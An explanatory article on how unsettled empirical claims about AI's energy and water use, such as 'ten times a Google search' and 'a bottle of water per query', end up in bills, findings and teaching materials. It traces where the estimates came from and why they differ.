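# Writing unsettled empirical claims about AI into law and school teaching

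## Empirical claims, and where laws and curricula put them

Many people have read or heard, in a newspaper or a classroom, some version of the claim that a question put to an AI chatbot uses a bottle of water and ten times as much electricity as a web search. In May 2025, Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, called both figures widely reported, though in Gilbert's version the bottle of water is for a whole conversation. Researchers dispute both figures. The estimate in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* is far below the electricity figure. For water, the software engineer Sean Goedecke modelled a much smaller amount, while Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers whose work produced the bottle figure, thinks the first estimate was too low, according to Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*.

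Unsettled empirical claims about AI now appear in bills, agency guidance and teaching materials, which often stay in use after the measurements behind them are out of date. How much that matters depends partly on what kind of statement the text contains and partly on who has the power to correct it.

### Claims, definitions, forecasts and judgements

An empirical claim is a statement that observation or measurement could show to be true or false. Legislation often places such claims beside statements that look similar but need different handling. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Edward Markey and four colleagues introduced on 9 June 2026, contains several of these statements within a page or two. In one opening paragraph the sponsors state, citing the Department of Energy, that data centre energy demand "has tripled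 in the last decade". That is an empirical claim, because enough meter readings and utility records could prove it wrong. The same sentence also contains a forecast that demand will double or triple again by 2028. A forecast can't be checked against the outcome until its date arrives, so before then a critic can only examine the method and the forecaster's record.

A little later, the bill defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as a facility, or a group of connected facilities, that runs or trains AI at scale and has a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. No measurement could refute this definition. It excludes a 49-megawatt building full of the same chips, but a critic could only argue that the sponsors chose a bad threshold.

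The view that generative AI's environmental harm makes it unethical to use, which Gilbert attributes to many people, is a value judgement. Measurements could weaken the argument by showing that the harm is tiny, but they can't establish how much harm is too much. Gilbert thinks personal use poses little threat to the climate, and concludes that there is little sense in discouraging people from using chatbots and that they would do better to insulate their homes. That conclusion is also a value judgement, because it depends on a view about what is worth asking of people as well as on figures.

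The sentence about the chatbot is mostly empirical, but it also depends on a definition. One typed question may set off several runs of the AI model, and an estimate has to count either one run or all of them. "Ten times" also requires a second measurement, of the web search, and an error there changes the ratio just as much.

### The watt-hour, the mean and the median

Estimates of the electricity an AI query uses are given in watt-hours (Wh). A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in one hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the usual unit on a household bill. A modern television draws about 100 watts, so it uses 100 Wh in an hour and 1 Wh in 36 seconds. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google engineers, estimates that a typical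 text request to the company's Gemini assistant uses less energy than nine seconds of television.

An electric oven uses 4 kWh in an hour, by Gilbert's figure. Even on a high estimate of the electricity a chatbot question uses, that is enough for more than 1,300 questions. How persuasive a figure for chatbot electricity use is depends a good deal on the comparison chosen. The electricity used by one question looks large next to a web search and negligible next to an hour of roasting, and both comparisons can be accurate.

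The word "typical" needs as much care as the unit. Suppose five people each send a chatbot one request, and the requests use 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4 Wh, the last because it asks for a long piece of reasoning. The mean is 1 Wh (5 Wh divided by five requests), and the median, or middle value, is 0.3 Wh. The median describes an ordinary request better, since four of the five requests used less than half the mean. But multiplying the median by five to get the total would give 1.5 Wh and miss 70 per cent of the electricity.

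The energy use of real requests is skewed in this way. Elsworth and colleagues reported a median because a small share of very long requests, or of requests to little-used models, pulls the mean away from anything a typical user causes. They calculated this median by ranking Google's models by average energy per request, finding the model that served the middle request, and reporting that model's average. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, wanted the total that an Australian university causes in a year, which requires the mean. In their model the mean request uses 2.7 times as much energy as the median one, and the most energy-intensive tenth of requests uses about 58 per cent of the electricity.

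Garland and Heneghan object to a *Washington Post* piece in which Dunn and Zhao compared a median query with one second of microwave use and equated a hundred questions with heating a burrito. They reply that an estimate for a hundred questions should use the mean and count the model runs those questions trigger. Their arithmetic is right, but how much it changes the answer depends on the user. In their own model, the mean for general chat, 0.26 Wh, is slightly below the median for all kinds of request together, so the burrito comparison may roughly hold for a person who only chats, but it will not hold for a student who submits long problems.

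### What makes a claim unsettled

An empirical claim is unsettled if competent, informed people still disagree about it or if its true value is changing. Public argument alone does not make a claim unsettled, because people also argue about things the evidence has long decided. Claims about how much electricity an AI query uses are unsettled. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo et al., 2025) notes that public estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. A gap that large can have four different causes, and a legislature or school that wanted to close it would need to know which one applied.

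Some claims are unsettled because the data are missing. CalMatters reporters, in LAist's *Newsom vetoed a data center water bill last year* (2026), put the water use of California's data centres in the billions of gallons but added that the public still does not know the total. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates of the energy AI tasks use, found only three companies that publish figures for a single query: Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. OpenAI did not explain its method, and Mistral's figures cover emissions and water but not energy. Everyone else has to infer energy use from chip specifications and guesses about how companies run their machines. Compulsory disclosure would help settle these claims, but more debate among outsiders would not.

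Estimates also differ because researchers count different things. An estimate's system boundary is the list of what it includes, which might be the chips alone, or also the rest of the data centre, the power plants that supply it, or the earlier work of training the model. Elsworth and colleagues compared two boundaries on Google's own equipment. When they counted only the active AI chips in the company's most efficient data centres, the median request used 0.10 Wh. When they added the ordinary processors, the idle machines kept in reserve and the cooling, and averaged across all sites, it used 0.24 Wh. Neither figure is wrong, and a shared definition would settle a disagreement between people who quote them, so this is the easiest of the four causes to remove.

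Better measurement cannot keep an energy figure from going out of date. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's median request used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because the company had moved to more efficient models. Meanwhile, people have begun to give AI systems much larger jobs. Bahi estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent, a system that writes and tests software over many steps, uses about 440 times the energy of a short chat answer, although that estimate rests on a single source. Because the energy of a fixed task has been falling while the tasks have been growing, a figure that was correct two years ago may now be too high or too low. Such a figure needs a date, which Bahi's database gives for every entry.

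The last cause is disagreement among experts who have the same data. The burrito dispute can be resolved if both sides say whether they mean a typical question or a total, but claims about causes are harder to settle. The sponsors of the U.S. Senate bill write that electricity prices have risen "as demand from data centers grows". The prices are public and so, roughly, is the growth in demand. But how much of the rise the data centres caused depends on what prices would have been without them, which can't be observed. Two economists could accept all the figures and still disagree about this. Neither disclosure nor an agreed boundary will settle such a claim, so a text that states it as fact takes a side.

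### Five places where a claim can stand

Google's figure fell 33-fold in twelve months. Few public texts can change that quickly, and how long an outdated number remains depends a great deal on where it appears.

A legislative finding is a factual statement that a legislature places in a law to explain why it acts; the European Union's counterpart is the recital. Legislators and their staff write findings, often with help from lobbyists. Once the law has passed, only another act can change them, which takes at least a legislative session and often years. Markey's bill has fourteen findings, two of which contain small errors. In one, the drafters forecast that very large data centres, known as hyperscale facilities, will consume 16 to 33 billion gallons a year by 2028, but they leave out the word "water". In the other, they attribute figures for household electricity prices to the "Energy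 Information Agency" instead of the Energy Information Administration. Senators could correct both in an afternoon while the bill is in committee.

Drafters disagree about whether findings belong in a law at all. *Are Legislative Findings and Declarations Necessary in Legislation?*, a column in the California Globe, describes two schools, one of which values findings because they help courts interpret ambiguous terms. Findings create no rights or duties, but in California they become part of the law, so the columnist wants them to be "factual, objective, and verifiable" and complains that some are biased opinions. European Union practice is more restrained. Under the *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for the people who draft EU legislation, recitals give reasons in non-mandatory language, and drafters of generally applicable acts need not recount the underlying facts, much less assess them.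 A drafter who follows that advice has little reason to put a per-query figure into law.

The operative clause is the part of a law that creates a duty, a right or a penalty. Legislators write it, usually with specialist drafting lawyers, and only the legislature can amend it. Amending it is as slow as amending a finding and meets more resistance, because companies will have planned around the wording. Laws are hard to pass quickly even when the subject is popular. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on data centre water use in 2025, and in September 2026 the state was still waiting to see whether he would sign a new one.

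Operative clauses usually assume facts rather than state them, typically in a number. The 50-megawatt threshold in Markey's bill makes sense only if the facilities below it matter much less than those above, an empirical claim the bill never states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill with the same threshold. An error in such an assumption can cost people money. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that under the Data Center Oversight Act, another House bill, companies that failed to report their energy and water use, or reported it misleadingly, could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

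A state legislature, or in some places a board of education acting under its authority, can also set requirements for what schools teach. Withdrawing or rewording a requirement again takes a session or more, and schools then need further time to replace materials and train teachers. A requirement to teach that an AI query uses a bottle of water would need rewording if the measurements changed, while a requirement to teach about AI and the environment would not.

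The next level below the statute is the agency standard or, in education, the curriculum framework, which sets out what pupils should learn in each subject and year. Agency staff or committees of teachers and specialists write these documents, and the agency can revise them without going back to the legislature. Consultation commonly stretches the work to a year or more, though, and many education authorities reopen a subject only every several years. The U.S. Senate bill would put the duty to report in the statute and have the Environmental Protection Agency, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others, write the guidelines for calculating the figures, which the agency could then revise without new legislation.

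A lesson is the quickest to correct, because the teacher or public body that wrote it can change it before the next class. But nobody has to change it, and copies already handed out stay as they were. One handout from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey puts the water used for a single conversation with ChatGPT at about 16.9 ounces, or one plastic bottle, in the same matter-of-fact tone as the rest of the sheet.

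## Electricity per query: from 3 watt-hours to 0.3

The claim that a chatbot question uses ten times the electricity of a web search comes from dividing a 2023 guess by a company figure from 2009. Researchers have since estimated that a short typed question uses about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the 2023 guess. Their estimates for the longer jobs that people now give AI systems range from about 1 Wh to several hundred, based on much less evidence.

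### Where "ten times a Google search" came from

Google (2009) published its figure of 0.0003 kWh (0.3 Wh) per search to rebut a claim that one search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. The company explained that each server involved works on an average query for a few thousandths of a second, and that the total includes work done in advance, such as building the search index. It gave no breakdown that an outsider could check.

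The "ten times" figure began as an estimate of cost in dollars. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. The Reuters article, carried by VOA as *Google Grits Over AI Costs* (2023), is about profit margins and includes Morgan Stanley's estimate that an ordinary search costs about a fifth of a cent. At 16.8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the American household price in Bahi's energy calculator, 0.3 Wh of electricity costs about 0.005 cents, a fortieth of Morgan Stanley's figure. Because electricity is such a small part of the total, a tenfold rise in cost can't be used to work out the change in electricity use. Hennessy also expected the extra expense to fall quickly, and called it a problem of a couple of years at worst.

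In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023), Alex de Vries, then a doctoral candidate in Amsterdam, turned the remark into an estimate of electricity. He multiplied Google's 0.3 Wh by Hennessy's ten and got roughly 3 Wh. He compared this with a separate calculation based on estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT in early 2023 and that the service answered 195 million requests a day. At 6.5 kilowatts each, those servers would use 564,000 kWh a day, or 2.9 Wh per request. The calculation assumes that every server runs at full power around the clock, which is presumably why de Vries wrote "at most" in front of the result, but it leaves out the electricity for cooling.

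The agreement between the two results is weak confirmation, because the first applies a price ratio to electricity and the second depends on SemiAnalysis's guess at the number of servers. De Vries also cited BLOOM, an open research model whose operators had metered 914 kWh over 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. He was more careful with these numbers than many of the people who quoted him. He warned against both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism, and suggested that regulators consider making companies disclose their figures.

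*Powering Intelligence* (2024), from the American electricity industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request, without the words "at most", and 0.3 Wh for a search. The International Energy Agency had already used the same comparison, as Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030* notes. Neither body had a newer measurement of a search. The search figure was fourteen years older than the ChatGPT figure, and in that time Google could have changed its chips, its data centres and the search engine itself. Epoch AI points out that a search could now use more or less than 0.3 Wh, especially since Google has added AI answers to its results. So even if 2.9 Wh had been exactly right for ChatGPT in 2023, the "ten times" ratio would still have been uncertain, because the electricity used by a search at that time was unknown.

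### Epoch AI's calculation, step by step

In February 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated the electricity of a ChatGPT query from the computing it requires. Its calculation has one line:

*energy = (output tokens × operations per token) ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × power draw*

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of a word. Epoch AI deliberately assumed a long answer of 500 output tokens, or about 400 words. The average answer in a large collection of chatbot conversations was under 270 tokens.

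To produce one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and many large models use only some of them, the active ones, for any given token. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. It used the high end, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter are active, which gives 100 billion active parameters. At two operations each, one token takes 200 billion operations and 500 tokens take 100 trillion.

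Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the period, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed the answer would take a tenth of a second. But chips that answer queries spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory, and Epoch AI assumed that they achieve 10 per cent of their top speed. One query then occupies one chip for about one second. (The user waits longer, because the chip works on many people's queries at once.)

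The last input is power, which for an H100 is rated at 700 watts, but the chip's share of the server and of the building's cooling brings the total to about 1,500. Tests by Microsoft researchers suggested that chips answering queries draw around 70 per cent of their peak, so Epoch AI used 1,050 watts. One second at that power is 1,050 watt-seconds, and dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 0.29 Wh, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.3.

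Every input either multiplies or divides the estimate, so doubling any input doubles or halves the estimate. Some inputs matter more than others only because they are much more uncertain. The table changes one input at a time and keeps Epoch AI's values for the rest.

| Input | Epoch AI's value | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | as above | none | 0.29 Wh |
| Output tokens | 500 | 265, about the average in the conversation data | 0.16 Wh |
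| Output tokens | 500 | 2,000, SemiAnalysis's assumption | 1.18 Wh |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 billion, from Epoch AI's best guess at total size | 0.15 Wh |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 175 billion, SemiAnalysis's assumption | 0.52 Wh |
| Chip speed | 989 trillion operations a second | twice that, with less precise arithmetic | 0.15 Wh |
| Utilisation | 10% | 5% | 0.59 Wh |
| Utilisation | 10% | 30%, the low end for training runs | 0.10 Wh |
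| Share of peak power | 70% | 60% | 0.25 Wh |
| Share of peak power | 70% | 100% | 0.42 Wh |

The assumed power draw hardly affects the estimate, because a chip cannot draw more than its peak. The length of the answer affects it a great deal, and is the only input a user can see. For a 1,500-word essay, the estimate is four times as high. Utilisation is the least certain input, because only the companies know it. Epoch AI supported its figure of 10 per cent with prices. It reckoned that a rented H100 at full utilisation could generate a million tokens from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B for about 22 cents, yet companies charged $3.50 on average. If the companies made no profit, those prices would imply a utilisation nearer 6 per cent, which would raise the estimate to almost half a watt-hour. Any profit in the $3.50 would mean that utilisation was higher than that.

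The same formula shows why the 2023 figure was so much higher. SemiAnalysis had assumed 2,000 output tokens and 175 billion active parameters, and de Vries had used the servers' full power draw. Putting those three assumptions into the formula raises Epoch AI's 0.29 Wh to 2.9 Wh. The match is partly luck, because SemiAnalysis also assumed an older chip and long inputs, but the three assumptions account for most of the gap. Epoch AI thinks the most important error was the answer length, since few people want 1,500 words from every question. It discounts the BLOOM measurement because BLOOM's operators handled only 558 requests an hour, one at a time, whereas a commercial service spreads each chip's electricity use over many simultaneous users.

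Epoch AI presented 0.3 Wh as an estimate and wrote that other reasonable inputs could give as little as 0.1 Wh or as much as 1 to 4 Wh. The figure also leaves out training. The training run for a model like GPT-4o drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. Spread over nine months of use at a billion messages a day, the rate at the time, that energy would add just under 0.2 Wh to each message. A newer Epoch AI figure, from Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*, includes a share of the energy used to develop the model and comes to about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The wider system boundary could account for much of the difference between 0.3 and 0.6, so the two figures alone don't show that chatbots' energy use per message doubled in a year and a half.

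### Long inputs

All of this applies to a short typed question. When a user uploads a document, the model has to process the whole text before it writes a word, which includes relating every token to the others. The energy needed to relate the tokens grows with the square of the text's length. Epoch AI estimated that 10,000 tokens of input, about a long magazine article, would raise the energy of a GPT-4o query to around 2.5 Wh. With 100,000 tokens, roughly 200 pages, it would take almost 40 Wh. The model does this processing only once per document, because it stores the results and reuses them for follow-up questions.

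The 40 Wh figure is probably too high for current systems. By the same method, a million tokens would need about a hundred times as much energy, and Google was already selling models that accept one or two million. Epoch AI concluded that Google had almost certainly found a more energy-efficient way to handle long texts, but did not know whether OpenAI had. Bahi's database also lists 40 Wh for a very long input, but from only one source, so it adds no support. Garland and Heneghan modelled long-document requests and got a mean of 0.32 Wh, barely more than their 0.26 Wh for general chat. Their documents may well be shorter than Epoch AI's, and they assumed a newer chip, but the gap between 0.32 and 40 Wh is so large that the energy needed to read a long report remains very uncertain.

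### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the company's first figure in a June 2025 blog post, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). "The average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours," Altman wrote, and compared this with running an oven for a little over a second. He did not say whether the average was a mean or a median, whether a "query" meant one exchange or a whole conversation, or whether the figure covered cooling, idle machines and the company's reasoning models. The difference between mean and median alone matters a good deal, because 0.34 Wh is close to the median request in Garland and Heneghan's model (0.30 Wh) but less than half the mean (0.80 Wh).

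Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, from Elsworth and colleagues, is much better evidence because the engineers metered the company's own machines and stated what they counted. By Bahi's reading of the study, AI chips account for 0.14 Wh and idle reserve machines for a tenth of the total. The figure excludes model training, hardware manufacturing and the user's phone or laptop. It is also a median for text prompts in the Gemini apps, so it doesn't apply to generated images or to Google's AI products for programmers.

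Critics of both companies have focused on what happens when people multiply these numbers. Garland and Heneghan calculate that an institution now understates its AI electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 if it multiplies a typical figure by the number of questions its members type, instead of using the mean and counting every model run. In their 2030 scenario, where agents do much more of the work, the factor is about 15. They estimate that a university with 20,000 students now causes 17.3 MWh of AI electricity use a year, with a plausible range from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. The understatement is large, but the corrected total is about what two American homes use in a year. In the 2030 scenario, the total is 287 MWh, or about 27 homes.

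The companies can fairly defend the size of the typical figure, if not its use. Garland and Heneghan did not adjust their model to fit any company's number, and OpenAI's 0.34 Wh, Google's 0.24 Wh and Microsoft's 0.31 Wh all fell near the middle of their results. The Microsoft number is the median in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which models a large commercial service and finds some public estimates 4 to 20 times too high. Bahi found five estimates between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh for the standard chatbots of 2025 and 2026. These estimates are not fully independent, because Garland and Heneghan took their 70 per cent power share and their allowance for idle machines from the Microsoft paper, and Epoch AI used the same 70 per cent. But Google's engineers metered the power draw instead of assuming it, and their result is the lowest of the five.

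Outsiders can only measure the electricity use of models that developers release for anyone to run. Reporters at *MIT Technology Review* did this in May 2025, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had declined to share useful numbers. Willison quotes their results for two sizes of Llama. The model with 8 billion parameters used 114 joules (0.03 Wh) per response, and the one with 405 billion used 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh). The larger model has about 50 times as many parameters and used about 59 times as much energy, which is good support for Epoch AI's method of estimating operations from parameters. The reporters measured only the chips and doubled the result to allow for the rest of the system, so the absolute values are rougher than the ratio.

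Different methods can give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two, even for the same model and answer length. *Harnessing MPI mutations for AI error detection* (2026), a paper about finding software bugs, uses an earlier estimate of 0.42 Wh for a GPT-4o query with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens. Epoch AI's formula gives 0.18 Wh for 300 output tokens.

### Reasoning, images and video

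Newer chatbots often write a long chain of working before the answer. Generating these tokens uses electricity even if the user never sees them. In early 2025 the Epoch AI piece compared three OpenAI models on five of its author's own past questions. The reasoning models o1 and o3-mini averaged nearly 1,400 tokens, compared with 540 for GPT-4o. If o1 used as much energy per token as GPT-4o, its average answer would have needed about 0.8 Wh.

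Later estimates are higher. Bahi gives 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, fourteen times the value for a short chat answer, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind the 4.7 Wh figure come from a single study, whose researchers inferred energy use from the speed of commercial services and assumptions about their hardware. Garland and Heneghan modelled the chips directly and got a mean of 1.6 Wh for ordinary reasoning and 5.5 Wh for hard problems. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on reducing the carbon emissions of AI agents, uses a published estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 query with 10,000 tokens in, 1,500 out and a high reasoning setting. Epoch AI's figure for an input of the same length was 2.5 Wh. GPT-5 may use that much more energy, or the method behind the 33.8 Wh estimate may overstate it, and only OpenAI has the data to show which.

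*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports metered energy use for small models on home equipment. A model with 4 billion parameters and its reasoning mode switched on used 3,590 joules of chip energy per prompt, almost exactly 1 Wh. A model with half a billion parameters and no reasoning used 98.6 joules, or 0.03 Wh. The researchers attribute the 36-fold gap to the reasoning mode, but that seems to be only part of the cause. The reasoning model wrote about 1,970 tokens against 515, which explains a factor of nearly four, and the eightfold difference in size is consistent with most of the rest. The larger model, still very small, used four times as much energy per prompt on one home graphics card as Google's median for far more capable systems, which save a lot of electricity by sharing each chip among many users.

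Generating an image uses less electricity than many people would guess. Bahi's reference value is 1.2 Wh per image, with a range from 0.6 to 13, or about three and a half times the value for a short text answer. For a short video clip the value is 124 Wh, but this is the median of only three estimates, which run from 4.3 to 944 Wh. The lowest is for one open model on a single chip, and the highest is for a newer version of another. With estimates so far apart, the median depends mainly on which models people happened to test. No provider has released measurements for its leading commercial video system that would narrow the range.

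### Agents that make many calls

An agent calls the model again at each step of its task, so the single query stops being a useful unit. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, about twelve per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that they used 170 kWh of electricity, with a range from 70 to 330, or about 150 Wh per prompt. Multiplying the number of prompts by a per-query chatbot figure would have given 0.3 kWh.

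The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is a guess, and most of the result depends on the figure for cache reads. These occur at every step, when the agent goes back over everything it has read and done so far. They made up 96 per cent of Hausfather's tokens, while the text the agent wrote made up 0.4 per cent. A cache read needs less energy than processing new text because the system has stored the earlier results. Hausfather assumed it needs 10 per cent as much, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices, and tried 1 and 25 per cent as limits. No company has published the true value.

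Couch (2026) had made a similar estimate from personal session logs in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. Couch started from Epoch AI's work and, as Bahi records, arrived at 390 Wh per million tokens of fresh input and a tenth of that for cache reads. The fresh-input rate is almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for long inputs, 40 Wh per 100,000 tokens or 400 Wh per million, which Epoch AI itself thought companies could improve on. At Couch's rate, cache reads alone would account for about 120 kWh over Hausfather's eight weeks. If Anthropic processes long texts with less energy than Epoch AI supposed, both Couch's and Hausfather's estimates are too high.

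Couch's median session used an estimated 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600 Wh, fifteen times as much. The estimates differ mainly because Hausfather gave the agent more work. Hausfather's median session processed about seventeen times as many tokens. Hausfather, who works for a Silicon Valley company and sometimes runs several agents at once, admits to being far from a typical user. The value for a delegated coding task in Bahi's database is based on the same logs, so it reflects one heavy user's habits.

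Other researchers have metered agents on equipment they control. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), twelve attempts at power-system tasks on a local machine used between 42 and 102 Wh each, with a median of 79. The machine drew only 25 to 34 watts on average, so it reached these totals by running for hours. In one 80-minute run on a different task, the agent's 152 calls to other software took 2.4 minutes, and the model was running for nearly all the rest. *AgentStop* (2026) tested agents on consumer devices. It describes coding tasks that can need 50 to 60 model calls, and puts the energy of a failed attempt at about 3 Wh, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed attempt at answering a question from the web.

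*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) reports that splitting a software job among several agents generally does not save energy. The researchers ran five kinds of task on three kinds of hardware, using a direct question to the model, one agent, two agents or four. The direct question used the least energy in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the four-agent team in none. An agent may still be worth the extra electricity if it succeeds where a single question fails, but comparing energy per run does not show whether it is.

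The table lists the main figures in date order. The first four rows describe a 2009 search engine and AI models from 2022 and early 2023, so they don't apply to current chatbots.

| Figure | Date | Model or service | What it counts | Statistic | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Wh | 2009 | Google search | Servers and index-building | Average | Google |
| 3.96 Wh | 2022 | BLOOM, in a research setting | Metered electricity while answering requests | Mean | BLOOM's researchers, cited by de Vries |
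| 3 Wh | 2023 | Any large language model | Nothing measured; ten times Google's 2009 figure | Guess | de Vries, from Hennessy's remark on cost |
| 2.9 Wh | 2023 | ChatGPT | Servers at full power, no cooling | Upper limit on the mean | de Vries, from SemiAnalysis |
| 0.3 Wh | February 2025 | GPT-4o, 500 tokens out | Chips, servers, cooling; no training | One modelled query | Epoch AI |
| 2.5 and 40 Wh | February 2025 | GPT-4o, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens in | As above | One modelled query each | Epoch AI |
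| 0.34 Wh | June 2025 | ChatGPT | Not stated | "Average", undefined | OpenAI's Altman, quoted by Willison |
| 0.24 Wh | 2025 | Gemini apps, text only | Chips, servers, idle machines, cooling; no training | Median | Elsworth and colleagues, at Google |
| 0.6 Wh | July 2026 | Free chatbots, 100-word message | Running the model plus a share of developing it | Typical message | Ostrovsky, at Epoch AI |
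| 150 Wh | August 2026 | Claude Code, one typed prompt | Token counts times assumed energy per token | Mean of one user's prompts | Hausfather, in Skeptical Science |
| 4.7 Wh | October 2026 | Reasoning answer, several models | Servers and cooling | Median of ten estimates | Bahi |
| 1.2 Wh | October 2026 | One generated image | Servers and cooling | Median of three estimates | Bahi |
| 124 Wh | October 2026 | One short video clip | Servers and cooling | Median of three estimates | Bahi |
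| 0.30 and 0.80 Wh | November 2026 | Six kinds of request to large models | Chips, servers, idle machines, cooling; no training | Median and mean | Garland and Heneghan |
| 79 Wh | November 2026 | Local agent, power-system task | The local machine's metered power | Median of twelve attempts | *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* |

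## Water per query: from a bottle to millilitres

The bottle of water figure comes from two estimates. In 2023 four American researchers calculated that GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, uses half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 responses. In September 2024 one of the four, Shaolei Ren, gave *The Washington Post* a much higher figure: 519 ml for a single 100-word email written by GPT-4. Google and OpenAI have since published figures of about 0.3 ml per query, and Ren now puts an ordinary chatbot response at about 15 ml. Most of the gap between the bottle and the recent figures comes from different estimates of electricity use, and a smaller part from whether they count the water that power plants use.

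### Cooling towers and power plants

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the data centre must release outdoors. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, describe the usual ways of doing this. In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates and carries heat away, while the rest returns to the building to collect more. Minerals build up in this water, so after three to ten rounds the operator has to replace it with clean water, often drinking water. Other data centres cool with outside air and evaporate water only when that air is too hot (above about 29°C) or too dry. Dry coolers evaporate no water, but they usually need more electricity.

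On-site water is the water a data centre uses for cooling, and off-site water is the water used to generate its electricity. Power plants that run on steam need cooling, and water evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

Both kinds can be stated as withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or as consumption, which is the part not returned, mostly because it evaporates. The two are fairly close for on-site cooling, since about 80 per cent of the water that Google's data centres withdraw evaporates. For electricity, however, generating an average American kilowatt-hour withdraws 43.8 litres but consumes only 3.1, because many plants return most of the water they take. All the per-query figures below are for consumption. Stating them as withdrawal would also be correct, but could make the off-site part 14 times larger.

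### The GPT-3 estimate

Li and colleagues' method needs only the energy of a request and three properties of the data centre:

*water = server energy × (on-site litres per kWh + PUE × off-site litres per kWh)*

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its servers use. It applies only to the off-site part because power plants supply the whole building. Since PUE is usually close to 1, a rough estimate can leave it out and multiply server energy by the sum of the two water rates.

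The researchers chose GPT-3 because it ran in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft publishes its PUE and on-site water use by location. They assumed 0.004 kWh (4 Wh) per response. Microsoft's American average is 0.55 litres per kWh on site with a PUE of 1.17, and the American grid consumes 3.142 litres per kWh. The sum in brackets is therefore 0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142, or 4.23 litres per kWh, and 0.004 kWh at that rate comes to 16.9 ml. A 500 ml bottle covers about 30 such responses. (The bottle also happens to hold 16.9 American fluid ounces, so the same number can mean one response or thirty, depending on the unit.)

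The table gives their results for some of the locations, which differ mainly in how the local grid generates its electricity.

| Location | On-site water per response | Off-site water per response | Total | Responses per 500 ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 ml | 7.0 ml | 7.1 ml | 70 |
| Texas | 1.0 ml | 6.6 ml | 7.6 ml | 66 |
| Virginia | 0.6 ml | 10.9 ml | 11.4 ml | 44 |
| U.S. average | 2.2 ml | 14.7 ml | 16.9 ml | 30 |
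| Arizona | 6.5 ml | 23.4 ml | 29.9 ml | 17 |
| Washington State | 3.8 ml | 43.7 ml | 47.5 ml | 11 |

The researchers summarised this as a bottle for "roughly 10-50 medium-length responses", though Texas and Ireland fall outside that range. Yearly averages also hide higher water use in summer. Microsoft's yearly average for Arizona is 1.63 litres per kWh on site, but another large data centre there used 9 litres per kWh in summer. At that rate, on-site water alone would come to 36 ml per response.

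The weakest input is the figure of 4 Wh per request. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 uses on the order of 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages, or 4 Wh a page. Li and colleagues applied this to a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output, which is less than a page. They reasoned that OpenAI had probably counted only the energy the chips used while generating the answer. In October 2024, Goedecke objected in *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml* that they had treated a page as a request, and that a typical conversation fills only one or two pages. He also judged that newer models needed about a tenth of GPT-3's energy, and arrived at about 5 ml for a whole conversation. His correction about pages is easy to check, but his energy estimate is a guess, because he inferred the newer model's electricity use from its speed.

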